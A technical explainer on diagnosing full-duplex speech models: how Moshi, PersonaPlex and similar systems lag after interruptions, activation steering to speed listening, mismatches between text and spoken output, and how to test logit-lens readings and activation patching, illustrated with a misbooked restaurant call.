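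Accounts of that smaller network differ. *Human-1* (Singh, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which adapts Moshi to Hindi, describes it as predicting 16 audio tokens per timestep, eight for each speaker. *RetroThinker* (2026) mentions only the eight for Moshi's own voice. The second description may simply omit the predictions of the user's audio because live conversation does not need them.

A score based on text would show whether the model expects the caller's next word. A high score based on audio would be much weaker evidence that the model is following the conversation, since it could merely reflect that a vowel is likely to continue for another 80 milliseconds.

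Raon-SpeechChat has no user audio tokens to score, because the user's speech enters its backbone as continuous vectors and the model predicts tokens only for the assistant's side. Its perception threshold is also far lower, at about 0.0075%. The label "perception" may therefore refer to a different measurement in this model.

Chang and colleagues call the scores "diagnostic approximations" and warn that they can be noisy for individual examples. They are better suited to averages over many conversations than to explaining what went wrong in a single call.

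### The delay after an interruption

To see how the scores change when a user interrupts, the researchers asked each model a question that calls for a long answer, such as how antibiotics work. Five seconds into the answer, they played one of the 100 user recordings. For comparison, they played the same recording to a model that was not speaking.

After the interruption, perception affinity took about 7 to 8 timesteps (roughly 0.6 seconds) to recover, a delay Chang and colleagues call state inertia. A caller can say "nine" in less time, so they may finish saying the new hour before the model's predictions have shifted to them.

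Generation affinity took even longer to change. It fell after about 5 timesteps (0.4 seconds) when the model had been silent, but stayed high for about 20 (1.6 seconds) when the user interrupted. Together, the two delays suggest that for about a second the model was predicting both streams to some degree. Listening and speaking are therefore not mutually exclusive, and a full-duplex model may need to do both at once, for instance to say "mm-hm" while the caller talks.

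Part of the delay in perception affinity could come from the abrupt change of topic rather than from a failure to listen. A complaint about a puppy is hard to predict in the middle of an explanation of antibiotics, so even a model that heard every word might assign the user's next words a low probability. The comparison recording doesn't rule this out, because it starts a new conversation instead of changing the topic of an existing one. Interrupting with a question about antibiotics would help separate the two causes. Researchers would also need to check whether the models miss what the user says.

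### Testing for the first word

Many interruptions begin with words that carry little information. A caller who says "Sorry, hold on, can we make it nine?" gives the model time to adjust before making the request. Chang and colleagues built the Zero-Buffer Benchmark to remove this buffer by putting the most important word first.

Each query describes a subject and asks for confirmation, as in "Banana is a yellow fruit, right?" Each of the 50 subjects has one true and one false description, which makes 100 queries. A model receives every query twice, once while it is giving a long answer and once without having been prompted to speak at length.

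Nvidia's speech recogniser Parakeet transcribes the replies, and GPT-4.1-mini grades the transcripts on two measures. Correctness is the share of replies that answer the query accurately. The initial-word occurrence rate is the share that explicitly name the subject or use a direct synonym, so "Yes, a bike has two wheels" counts for a query about a bicycle.

The second measure tests for the suspected fault more directly, but it can underestimate what a model heard, since a plain "yes" or "it does" scores zero even if the model recognised the subject. It can also occasionally overestimate what the model heard, because a model that catches only "is a yellow fruit" might guess "banana". Queries with false descriptions are better evidence because "is a red fruit" would more naturally suggest an apple, so it would be useful to report results for true and false descriptions separately.

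Correctness is harder to interpret. Half of the descriptions are true, so a model that always agreed would score about 0.5 if the grader accepted a plain "yes". PersonaPlex did no better, scoring 0.49 without an interruption. In one of the study's examples, a model hears the subject but wrongly agrees that a bicycle has four wheels. The grader also gives zero to a reply that continues with the old topic, so a drop in correctness may mean that the model failed to switch to the new question, even if it could not have answered it reliably.

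### Steering towards the user

Chang and colleagues then tried to shorten the delay with activation steering. They collected hidden states from the original turn-by-turn conversations, which contain no interruptions or benchmark queries, and calculated the perception vector $v$, the average listening state minus the average speaking state:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{perc}} - \bar{h}_{\text{gen}}$$

The first average covers the perception-dominant timesteps and the second the generation-dominant ones, both at the layer where the researchers intervene.

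A simple detector watches for a rise in the energy of the user's audio. When it registers an interruption at timestep $t_{\text{int}}$, the system adds the vector to the hidden state $h_t$ and reduces its strength over the next few timesteps:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t - t_{\text{int}}}{\Delta T}\right)v, \qquad t_{\text{int}} \le t < t_{\text{int}} + \Delta T$$

In all three models, $\Delta T$ is 3 timesteps, so the vector starts at full strength, drops to two thirds, then one third, and is gone after 0.24 seconds. The researchers applied it at layer 23 with $\alpha = 5.5$ in PersonaPlex and Moshi, and at layer 26 with $\alpha = 1.2$ in Raon-SpeechChat.

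Suppose a toy model's hidden state averages (1, 4) while it speaks and (3, 4) while it listens. The perception vector is (2, 0). With $\alpha = 5.5$, the system adds (11, 0) at the first timestep, about (7.3, 0) at the second and about (3.7, 0) at the third. The first addition would move an average speaking state to (12, 4), far beyond the listening average of (3, 4).

The table gives the benchmark results as shares of the 100 queries, with one standard error.

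| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct answer | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| PersonaPlex | First word mentioned | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Moshi | Correct answer | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| Moshi | First word mentioned | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
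| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct answer | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | First word mentioned | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |

Interruptions roughly halved how often each model mentioned the first word. In PersonaPlex and Moshi, steering recovered more than 90% of that loss. Their gains of 32 and 35 percentage points are about five standard errors, assuming the conditions are independent. Moshi's 12-point gain in correctness is less certain, at just under two standard errors, and so is Raon-SpeechChat's 8-point gain in mentioning the first word.

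### How well does the repair support the diagnosis?

The perception vector came from unrelated conversations, so it can't have supplied the word "banana". When PersonaPlex names the subject more often after steering, the extra information must come from the user's audio or from a guess based on the rest of the query. The first-word results are therefore good evidence that the interrupted models had received usable sound but failed to use it.

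For each timestep of the query, Chang and colleagues also measured how strongly the following timesteps attended to it, averaged over all the attention heads in a layer. As expected, an interruption reduced attention to the start of the query, and steering brought it close to the uninterrupted level.

The explanation fits Raon-SpeechChat poorly. With steering, the model answered 17 of the 100 interrupted queries correctly, compared with 10 when it wasn't interrupted. If steering only undid the delay, the steered score should be at most about 10. The steered model also mentioned the first word less often than the uninterrupted one (0.24 against 0.29), so better hearing is unlikely to explain the extra correct answers. Steering may have made the model more likely to respond to the query at all, or to agree with it. But the difference between 10 and 17 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it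 could also be chance.

The size of the intervention is another reason for caution. With $\alpha = 5.5$, the first push in PersonaPlex and Moshi is more than five times the average difference between their speaking and listening states. Later layers normalise the steered state, which limits the effect of its length, but it still points much further in the listening direction than an ordinary state, so the models do not simply return to normal listening. The size of the push can't fully explain Raon-SpeechChat's result, since its push was much smaller.

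Chang and colleagues chose the layer and strength for PersonaPlex by searching on the benchmark itself, and the table shows the best scores from that search. PersonaPlex's results are therefore probably somewhat too favourable. Moshi's results are more convincing in this respect, because it used the settings found for PersonaPlex and its first-word score still more than doubled.

The vector may also work by making the model stop talking. A change at layer 23 can't directly affect the layers below it, which make up most of the layers averaged in the affinity scores. But a full-duplex model receives its own output as input at the next timestep. If steering makes PersonaPlex stop talking sooner, all of its layers receive less of its own speech, and perception affinity may recover for that reason. The listening and speaking states form separate clusters when projected onto their main directions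 of variation, but the model is also silent in most of the listening examples, so the vector could represent silence as much as attention to the user.

A developer could test this by forcing the model to be silent when the interruption begins, without adding the vector. Défossez and colleagues showed that forcing a particular text token makes Moshi start talking immediately, so controlling its speech through the text stream seems feasible. If forced silence worked as well as the vector, it would be a simpler repair and would suggest that the model's own speech interferes with its listening. A developer could also add a random vector of the same length to see whether any strong disturbance makes the model abandon its old answer. The benchmark compared only the three conditions in the table.

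### Interruptions in practice

A developer who relied on an ordinary benchmark could easily miss this fault. Roy and colleagues found that PersonaPlex responded every time on the interruption tasks in Full-Duplex-Bench, after an average of 0.40 seconds. Its answers scored 4.21 out of 5 when rated by GPT-4o.

Chang and colleagues ran their own version of these tasks and found no clear effect from steering. PersonaPlex scored 3.34 without steering and 3.41 with it, Moshi 3.45 and 3.36, and Raon-SpeechChat 2.41 in both cases, with standard errors of 0.08 to 0.09. They note that these interruptions often start with phrases such as "Hold on", so the models have time to adjust before the important words arrive. Steering should therefore help most with abrupt corrections such as "Nine, please, not five."

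It also depends on detecting the interruption correctly. A detector that reacts only to sound energy can mistake a cough or a slammed door for speech. To simulate such mistakes, Chang and colleagues added the perception vector at random moments while the models were answering benchmark queries. Answer quality fell gradually as the false triggers became more frequent, so an occasional mistake did limited damage. PersonaPlex performed best with three timesteps of steering, and gradually worse as the steering extended further into the user's query.

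## How much of the spoken output can decoded text explain?

Even if a developer decodes the right hour just before the restaurant assistant replies, the model still has to turn that word into sound. Interleaved models do this in their last few layers, which convert text-like states back into audio tokens. Other models use a separate network for the voice, and that network can drop a word, mispronounce it or say it in the wrong tone even when the text is correct.

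### How Moshi's text leads its voice

Moshi generates text before audio within each 80-millisecond step. If "nine" is a single text token and takes 400 milliseconds to say, it spans five steps. Moshi generates the token in the first step and padding in the other four, so it produces most of the word's sound after it has generated the text.

Défossez and colleagues showed how much this order matters by training two variants of Moshi with a two-second gap between text and audio. In the first, the text came first and the researchers supplied it. A recogniser transcribed the resulting speech with a word error rate of 4.7%. In the second, the audio came first and the model transcribed it with an error rate of 5.7%. Whichever stream comes first therefore determines the words in the other. In conversation, Moshi's text has almost no head start, so its speech may follow the text less closely than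 in the first variant.

The researchers also trained versions of Moshi without a text stream. Adding the stream raised accuracy on spoken questions from 9.2% to 26.6% on Web Questions, from 21.0% to 62.3% on Llama Questions and from 7.3% to 22.8% on TriviaQA. When the models had to continue three-second recordings, the average transcript grew from 602 to 1,920 characters, and the transcripts were easier for a small text model to predict. The text stream therefore helps Moshi produce sensible speech. But these comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't show how closely the speech follows the text in a given reply. The network that predicts the audio also receives the main network's hidden state, which can carry information missing from the text token.

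The first of the eight audio tokens in each step carries mostly linguistic content and the rest acoustic detail. Défossez and colleagues tested the first token by measuring how often its vectors failed to distinguish syllables such as "beg" and "bag". The error rate was 23.3% before they trained the first codebook to match WavLM, and 8.1% in the design that gives that codebook a separate quantiser.

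By a rough calculation, Moshi's audio tokens can carry far more information than its text tokens. Each audio token is one of 2,048 codes, or 11 bits, and Moshi's voice uses 100 of them a second, or 1,100 bits. Three or four text tokens a second, each chosen from 32,000, carry at most 60 bits. These figures are limits on capacity rather than measurements of content, but the audio tokens have plenty of room for pitch, pace and voice as well as the words.

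### Speech from hidden states

In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker has to wait for the Thinker's text. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, built a model called PRIME-Speech that starts from hidden states instead. They froze a version of Phi-4-Multimodal and added an audio branch about two thirds of the way up. From there, the original layers go on to produce text while ten new layers produce audio tokens. At step $s$, the branch receives

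$$h_s^{\text{mix}} = h_s^{\text{mid}} + e_{s-1} + r_{s-1}$$

where $h_s^{\text{mid}}$ is the backbone's hidden state, $e_{s-1}$ is the embedding of the previous text token, and $r_{s-1}$ is the average embedding of the audio tokens from the previous step. The current text token is not part of the input. If the model is about to write "nine", the audio branch can use that information immediately only if the hidden state contains it.

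Decoding this layer could therefore help explain the speech more directly than decoding Qwen3-Omni's Thinker. But Hu and colleagues did not decode it. The branch also receives earlier text, so it isn't clear how much each input contributes.

Timing would complicate using decoded text to explain the spoken output, because a word decoded at one step may belong to a later part of the sentence than the sound from the same step. In its fastest setting, PRIME-Speech produces one text token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or about six a second. Spoken English needs only three or four a second, so the text finishes well before the voice does.

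An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that speech can fail completely while the text remains intact. PRIME-Speech normally clears its stored audio history before each reply but keeps the text history. The researchers had it keep both in 28 conversations with 179 turns. The word error rate between the speech and the model's own text rose from 2.77% in the first turn to 65.57% in the third and 129.63% in the fourth. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. From the fifth turn on, none of the spoken answers were correct. With the audio history cleared, the error rate stayed below 4% throughout.

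The audio branch can't change the frozen text path, so the written answers should have been the same in both conditions. A developer who decoded only the backbone would have found nothing wrong with those answers.

### Comparing the text with the sound

The simplest check for such faults is to transcribe the generated audio and compare the result with the text stream from the same reply. The usual measure is the word error rate:

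$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, dropped and added words, and $N$ is the number of words in the text. Suppose the assistant writes "Certainly, I have you down for a table at nine" but says "five" instead of "nine". One of ten words is wrong, so the error rate is 10%. Dropping "Certainly" would also give 10%, although the caller would hardly mind. For bookings, a developer should therefore separately check whether the spoken hour matches the written one.

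Both texts need the same formatting before they are compared. Otherwise, if the model writes "9" and the recogniser writes "nine", the comparison counts an error even though the speech is correct, as the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) notes. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese spoken conversation, includes this formatting step in its consistency score.

Hu and colleagues ran this check on several models, using Whisper to transcribe the speech. The table gives the word error rate between each model's speech and its text.

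| Model | Spoken questions | Conversations with several turns |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME-Speech | 3.33% | 3.34% |
| VocalNet | 7.68% | 8.52% |
| Step-Audio-2-Mini | 8.56% | 6.15% |
| Kimi-Audio | 14.85% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 14.92% | 11.28% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 21.5% | 4.23% |

Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate is five times higher on questions than in conversations, so a single figure can't describe how closely a model's speech matches its text. *InteractiveOmni* (2025) reports an error rate of 2.72% when the model only had to read English sentences aloud, so poor pronunciation is unlikely to explain most of its 21.5% error rate on questions.

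The form and length of the answers may be a better explanation. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a benchmark for Mandarin conversation, found that several models voiced short answers accurately but repeated phrases, left out fragments or stopped too early in longer ones. It also notes that advanced models often write bullet points and mathematical expressions, which are awkward to speak. Hu and colleagues' rates do not separate such faults from formatting differences, so they don't measure the share of words a listener would hear wrongly.

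The spoken answer should be compared with text from the same reply rather than from a text-only run. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested Step-Audio 2 and Baichuan-Audio on the same spoken questions with and without speech output. The models' written answers were substantially less accurate when they also produced speech. Someone who compared the spoken answer with the text-only answer might therefore attribute an error to speech generation when it was already in the text produced alongside the speech.

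The recogniser makes mistakes too, so an error rate close to the 8.5% of a conventional synthesiser may be weak evidence about the model. Whisper's transcript can also hide errors in the speech. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists typical speech synthesis errors, such as pronouncing "Polish" like "polish" or mispronouncing a name like "Buccleuch". A recogniser that relies on context may still write "Polish" when the speech has "polish", much as Whisper wrote "rice" when the recording had "lice".

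A second recogniser would help identify some of these errors, but people still need to listen to a sample of the replies. The sample should include replies where the transcript matches the text, since a recogniser may have corrected a mispronunciation. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) used human listeners to check some of its cases because recognisers tend to miss errors in pauses and intonation.

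Developers can also use the comparison to choose among several outputs. Arora, Tian and colleagues generated ten spoken versions of each reply and kept the one that best matched the text. They also removed hallucinated text and limited the length of replies. Together, these steps reduced the word error rate on telephone conversations from 42.0% to 13.6%, so selection doesn't account for all of the improvement. If the same recogniser both selects and grades the samples, the error rate will also make the speech seem more accurate than it sounds to a listener.

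### What the words leave out

An accurate transcript leaves much of the speech unexplained. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), two people who read the same text matched on emphasis for 64.2% of the words. Classifiers that used one speaker's recordings matched that speaker's emphasis on about 80% of words and the other speaker's on about 66%. The sample was small, but the results suggest that emphasis depends on the individual reading as well as the text. Even a perfect decoding of "Nine is fine" would not show whether the assistant will stress "nine" or "fine".

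Tone can also contradict the words. The scoring guide in *EmoS* (2026), a framework for testing emotional responses, has a separate level for replies whose words suit the caller's emotion but whose tone is mechanical or wrong. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) used a language model to sort synthesised quotations by how well their emotion fitted the story. IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system, produced many fitting readings but also the most with the wrong or opposite emotion. Giving it context greatly reduced those errors.

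Few published studies report how often such contradictions occur in speech-to-speech models. Most benchmarks instead measure whether the delivery suits the situation. *OmniACBench* (2026), for example, tested eight models and found that even Qwen3-Omni was weak at fitting its delivery to the context. Many of the models also failed to keep to the text they were supposed to say. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), which tests acted dialogue, word accuracy did not show which systems could perform a scene expressively.

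Researchers therefore measure several properties of the sound itself. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, 2026) scores the coherence of the transcript separately from speech sounds, speaker consistency and emotion. To test whether Moshi keeps its own voice, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation and compared each of Moshi's later segments with the first segment from each speaker. In 133 of 10,382 cases (1.3%), Moshi's voice was closer to the other speaker's, which the text stream would not show.

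A list of words also does not record overlap between speakers. At one setting for random sampling, Moshi's generated dialogues contained about a third as much overlapping speech as real telephone calls. At a higher setting, they contained about a quarter more than real calls. This setting affects how the system draws tokens from the model's predictions, so a developer can't work out its effect from a decoded word alone.

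### Finding features for sound

Sparse autoencoders, which helped to reduce Whisper's hallucinations, also offer a way to study properties that have no word in the model's output. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the standard form for splitting a hidden state $h$ into features:

$$z = f\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the strength of every feature, and training keeps most of these strengths at zero. The second formula rebuilds the hidden state from the active features. A state might consist mainly of one feature for an "n" sound and another for laughter. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents.

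*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin et al., 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to CosyVoice3, which reads supplied text aloud. Each of the model's hidden states has 896 numbers, and the autoencoders described each state with about 50 of 16,384 features. For every feature, the researchers collected the 20 positions where it was strongest and checked whether these were text or speech. Gemini then labelled features from the surrounding text, from one-second audio clips, or from both.

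At layer 12, 47.3% of the features responded to both text and speech. At layer 20, 74.3% responded mainly to speech, including features for the "k" sound, laughter, screams and breathing. In the final layer, 83.1% responded mainly to text, which is surprising because this layer has to predict speech tokens. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the model returns to a text-like form before its output step. But the sequences they recorded at this layer were much shorter and contained mostly text positions, so the result may be due to how they collected the data.

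Labels for speech features were much less reliable than labels for text features. Gemini judged whether new examples fitted each label. At layer 20, text features scored 0.921, speech features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini also wrote the labels, so these scores may be too high.

Changing the features provides better evidence. Koriagin and colleagues strengthened or weakened one feature at a time during generation, using 40 voices and 10 texts. The table shows averages of automatic measurements of the audio.

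| Feature | Measurement | Unchanged | Changed one way | Changed the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 | – |
| Speaker gender | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 | 0.063 |
| Speech rate | Duration of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 10.57 s | 2.75 s |

The researchers report that changing the speech rate preserved the words. These features therefore affect how CosyVoice3 sounds, and a decoded list of words would not have revealed them. The researchers chose candidates partly by testing their effect on the sound, so a typical feature probably gives much less control over it. The method also loses some detail because the autoencoder accounted for only 82% of the variation in the hidden states at layer 20.

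CosyVoice3 takes the words it speaks as input, so it is more like Qwen3-Omni's Talker than a complete speech-to-speech model. It does not have to process an irritated caller's speech or determine the response. If the restaurant assistant answered that caller with a laugh, a feature like the one for laughter might show where in the voice network the laugh arose, but its cause could still be in the backbone.

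## How should a decoded reading be tested before it guides a repair?

Suppose the restaurant assistant has confirmed a table at five for a caller who asked for nine, and a developer finds "nine" in its hidden states. Before concluding that the assistant recognized the hour correctly and retraining it on booking decisions, the developer should compare readings from several points in the call and check that each one depends on what the caller said. If "nine" appeared by chance, the assistant may have misrecognized the hour, and retraining it on booking decisions would not fix that.

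### What the readings suggest

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, sort the failures of audio models into three kinds. The sound may never reach the backbone in usable form, the backbone may represent the wrong category, or it may represent the right category without expressing it in the answer. They studied models that only write text, so their scheme doesn't cover faults in the voice. The table below adds a voice fault, using a constructed example. In every row, the caller says "nine", the prompt lists a free table at five, and the assistant says "five" aloud.

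| Reading at the caller's "nine" | Reading just before the reply | Text stream | Suspected fault | Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| five | five | five | The model misheard the hour | "Five" comes from the prompt | Move the free table to six and keep the recording |
| no hour | five | five | The model lost the hour early on | The decoding method misses it | Train a probe on recordings of all twelve hours |
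| nine | five | five | The model heard nine but chose the free table | "Nine" is a chance hit, or the reply doesn't depend on it | List every hour as free |
| nine | nine | five | The model changed its answer late | "Nine" only echoes the request | Replace "nine" with "eight" at that point and watch the reply |
| nine | nine | nine | The voice network said the wrong word | A recogniser misheard the voice | Listen to the audio, then generate it again from the same text |

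The third row fits the developer's first conclusion. When every hour is free, availability gives no reason to choose five. If the assistant now confirms nine, and also confirms other hours when callers ask for them, the caller's hour was reaching the reply and the booking decision needs work. If it still says "five", either the reading was false or the reply did not depend on it.

A call can also contain more than one fault. For example, an assistant that did not hear the hour clearly might fall back on the free table in its prompt, and no row covers that combination.

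### Why a search finds words by chance

Suppose the model has 28 layers and the caller's "nine" covers 12 audio positions. The developer then has 336 lists of candidates to look through. If each list holds the 30 highest-ranked of 32,000 tokens, a token picked at random has a chance of about 0.1% of being in any one of them. If the lists were independent, the probability of at least one chance hit would be

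$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{336} \approx 0.285$$

So a word unrelated to the recording would appear in about 28.5% of cases. A developer who accepted any hour from one to twelve would have 4,032 chances to find a match, and would find one in about 98% of calls.

Real lists are not independent, because each layer only adds to the state it receives. Of the words that Sternberg and colleagues found among the ten best candidates, 37.7% stayed there for at least five layers in a row. If all 28 layers always produced the same list, the developer would have only 12 independent chances, and the probability of a false hit would fall to about 1.2%. But "nine" is a fairly common word, which may rank higher than a random token whatever the audio contains. The calculation therefore can't give a threshold for real readings.

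The developer should compare "nine" with a baseline that goes through the same search, by counting how often "eight", "seven" and the other hours appear in the same 336 lists. Comparing the best of 336 readings for "nine" with a single reading for "eight" would make almost any word look meaningful. Sternberg and colleagues put their comparison words through the same search as the spoken words.

### Controls and what they exclude

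No single control excludes every alternative, so a developer needs several.

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Other hours and equally common words, in the same search | A hit that comes from the length of the search or from a common word | The prompt may favour one hour |
| Silence instead of the caller | A reading that comes from the prompt alone | Silence may itself cause odd output |
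| The same request with another hour | A guess from the rest of the sentence | The reply may not use the reading |
| The recording cut into tiny pieces and shuffled | A reading that depends only on loudness or background noise | Some speech sounds may survive |
| The same network with random weights | Probe accuracy that needs no learned features | The probe may recognise sounds rather than words |
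| A layer and position fixed in advance | A hit that comes from picking the best result | A real signal may lie elsewhere |
| A second decoding method | A quirk of the first method | Both may use the wrong audio positions |

Swapping in a different hour is more informative than using silence, because the reading should change to match the new recording. One success is still weak evidence, since a model that ranked the twelve hours at random would put the right one first in one call out of 12. Three calls with different hours would all succeed by chance only once in 1,728 attempts, assuming the calls are independent.

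Probes can score surprisingly well even on a speech encoder with random weights. Peng and Nuchged trained probes to distinguish four emotions, where guessing gives 25%. When they replaced the speech encoder's weights with random ones, the probes typically still scored between 38% and 60%, because the network's structure and the recordings provide some information. On one collection of acted speech, a probe on the output of Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter scored 54%, which is well above chance but below the random version's score of about 60%. Peng and Nuchged initialised the random weights differently across models, so they compare each model only with its own random-weight baseline. Control tasks serve a separate purpose, which is to test whether a probe has memorised its labels.

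The logit lens finds fewer words when the developer fixes the position in advance. Sternberg and colleagues counted a hit in any layer. In their main model, the lens found 61.7% of words when they accepted any position within the word, 38.6% when they accepted only the last quarter, 33.9% at the last position and 9.2% at the first. The last quarter is a reasonable compromise, but the developer has to choose it before looking at the failed call.

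Agreement between two decoding methods supports a reading only if the methods could fail independently. For example, if the alignment has assigned the caller's "at" to the positions for "nine", the logit lens and the latent lens will both decode the wrong hidden states.

### Choosing the layer

A layer number or confidence threshold chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another, where the same layer may be useless. Peng and Nuchged found that logit lens readings of emotion in acted speech were clearest at layer 25 of 28 in Audio Flamingo 3 and at layer 32 of 32 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to two models during transcription and found that the next token began to appear among the ten best candidates around layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio, but only around layer 29 in Whisper's decoder. In Whisper's first decoder layer, the lens gave its top token a probability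 of almost 100%, though the model was still far from its final prediction.

The best layer can also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed one of ten background sounds, such as rain, into a user's first utterance. After up to 16 turns of dialogue, they asked the model in writing what the sound had been. When the question followed immediately, a probe at its last position in Qwen2.5-Omni identified the sound 50% of the time by layer 5. In longer dialogues, accuracy stayed at around 20% up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 16 and 21. A developer who chose layer 5 from short test calls would miss much of what the model retained in long ones.

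Some models have branches instead of a single series of layers. In Kimi-Audio, the main network passes its states to a separate branch before it produces text, so Xiao and colleagues could not shift their intervention across layers as they did in the two Qwen models. PRIME-Speech splits into text and audio branches partway up, so a reading taken above the split applies to only one branch.

The developer should choose the layer using one set of calls and test it on other calls with different speakers. The first set should include calls that the assistant got wrong. At layer 25 in the longest dialogues, Xiao and colleagues' probe was right 70% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on questions that the model answered wrongly. A method tuned on successful calls may therefore look more reliable than it will be on the failed calls that the developer needs to repair.

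### Swapping "nine" and "five"

Decoding can show that a hidden state contains "nine", and activation patching can then test whether that state affects the reply. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using two inputs that differ only in the property of interest (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). For instance, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" traces how a model handles the landmark, while comparing the first phrase with its Italian translation traces how it handles the language.

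For the assistant, such a minimal pair would be "Can I have a table at nine?" and "Can I have a table at five?", spoken in the same voice and with tables free at every hour. If a man read one and a woman read the other, the patch would transfer the voice as well as the hour.

The developer runs the model on the "nine" recording and saves its hidden states. In a second run, on the "five" recording, the developer overwrites the states at the caller's last word with the saved ones. Both runs should use the same beginning of the reply, "Certainly, I have you down for a table at", so that the next word is the hour. A convenient measure of the effect is

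$$E = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{five}}}{d_{\text{nine}} - d_{\text{five}}}, \qquad d = \log p(\text{nine}) - \log p(\text{five})$$

where $d$ shows how strongly the model prefers "nine" in each run. If $d$ is 4 for the "nine" recording, −4 for the "five" recording and 2 after the patch, the effect is 0.75. The patch has moved the preference three quarters of the way.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing the metric or the way the input is corrupted can lead to quite different results. The developer should therefore also record which hour the assistant actually says.

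Speech complicates the procedure because two words rarely last equally long. "Nine" might fill five of Moshi's positions and "five" six. The developer first has to find where each word starts and ends. To trace facts in SpiritLM, Modica and colleagues used forced alignment, which matches a known transcript to the sound, and checked the segments by hand. The developer can then synthesise both words with the same duration, or stretch one recording, and add silence so that everything afterwards lines up. The developer can also match positions by their relative place in the word, but with five saved states for six positions, one state has to be used twice.

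Even with perfect alignment, a patch at "nine" may miss some of the information about the hour. Whisper's encoder processes the whole recording at once, so in models that use it, the surrounding positions may also hold some of that information. If patching the word alone has little effect, the developer should try a wider stretch before concluding that the reply does not depend on the hour.

Peng and Nuchged, like Xiao and colleagues, avoided the alignment problem by patching the last position before the answer, which every recording has. But a state so close to the output may already contain the answer. Peng and Nuchged patched the last layer of DeSTA2.5-Audio for some of the emotion tests. Replacing the final state at the position that produces the answer amounts to replacing the answer, so it can't show how the model processed the sound.

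### What a successful patch shows

If states from the "nine" recording make the assistant say "nine" in the "five" run, they are sufficient to change the hour in that setting. The developer tests whether they are also necessary by reversing the patch, copying states from the "five" run into the "nine" run to see whether "nine" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If the caller says "Nine, yes, nine", replacing only one of the two words may change nothing, because the other is enough. If a reply depends on two pieces of information and both are wrong, correcting only one may not fix the reply.

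A positive result also applies only to what differs between the two recordings. Both callers ask for a table, so the experiment can't show which states the model uses to identify the request as a booking.

The minimal pair shows how the hour normally reaches the reply. To examine the failed call, the developer needs as a donor another recording of "nine" that the assistant handled correctly. If copying the donor's states into the failed call at the caller's word corrects the reply, the failed recording probably produced poor states there, which suggests a fault in perception. If the reply remains "five", the fault more likely lies later.

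Xiao and colleagues patched failed cases in this way, but at the last position of the question. In Qwen2.5-Omni's longest dialogues, accuracy on these cases rose from 13% to 75% when the donor had the same background sound and had led to a correct answer. It reached only 17% when the donor had a different sound, and 22% when the donor had the same sound but had led to a wrong answer. These comparisons rule out the possibility that any disturbance would help.

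The researchers conclude that the failed states held the sound in a form that later layers couldn't use. But the same pattern would appear if the patch copied the donor's answer, because a donor would then correct a question about rain only if it had answered "rain" itself. Patching the audio positions instead would help distinguish these explanations.

### When patching misleads

A patch can create a state that never occurs in normal use. The patched position may now indicate "nine" while the neighbouring positions still indicate "five", and the model's response to this mixture may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary calls. Noise and zeros can be even less natural than states from another recording. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, results with random noise are very sensitive to its strength, because the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker.

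Xiao and colleagues also patched other layers, but always inserted the donor's state from the layer where their probe worked best. Patching eight layers lower raised accuracy by at most seven percentage points, which they take as evidence that the useful information lies higher up. It could equally mean that the lower layer could not process a state from a much higher one. Saving and inserting the state at the same layer would avoid this problem.

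A simple check for the assistant is to patch one recording of "nine" with another recording of "nine" from the same speaker. If the hour changes, the procedure itself is disrupting the model. Without this check, damage to the model's ability to answer can look like lost information about the speech, as it can in the erasure experiments on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

Backup pathways cause the opposite error by making an important component look unimportant. In some text models, other components take over when researchers disable the one that normally does a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that normally added 10 points to the score for "nine" would lower the score by only 3. Patching the main component and its suspected backup together can reveal their joint effect.

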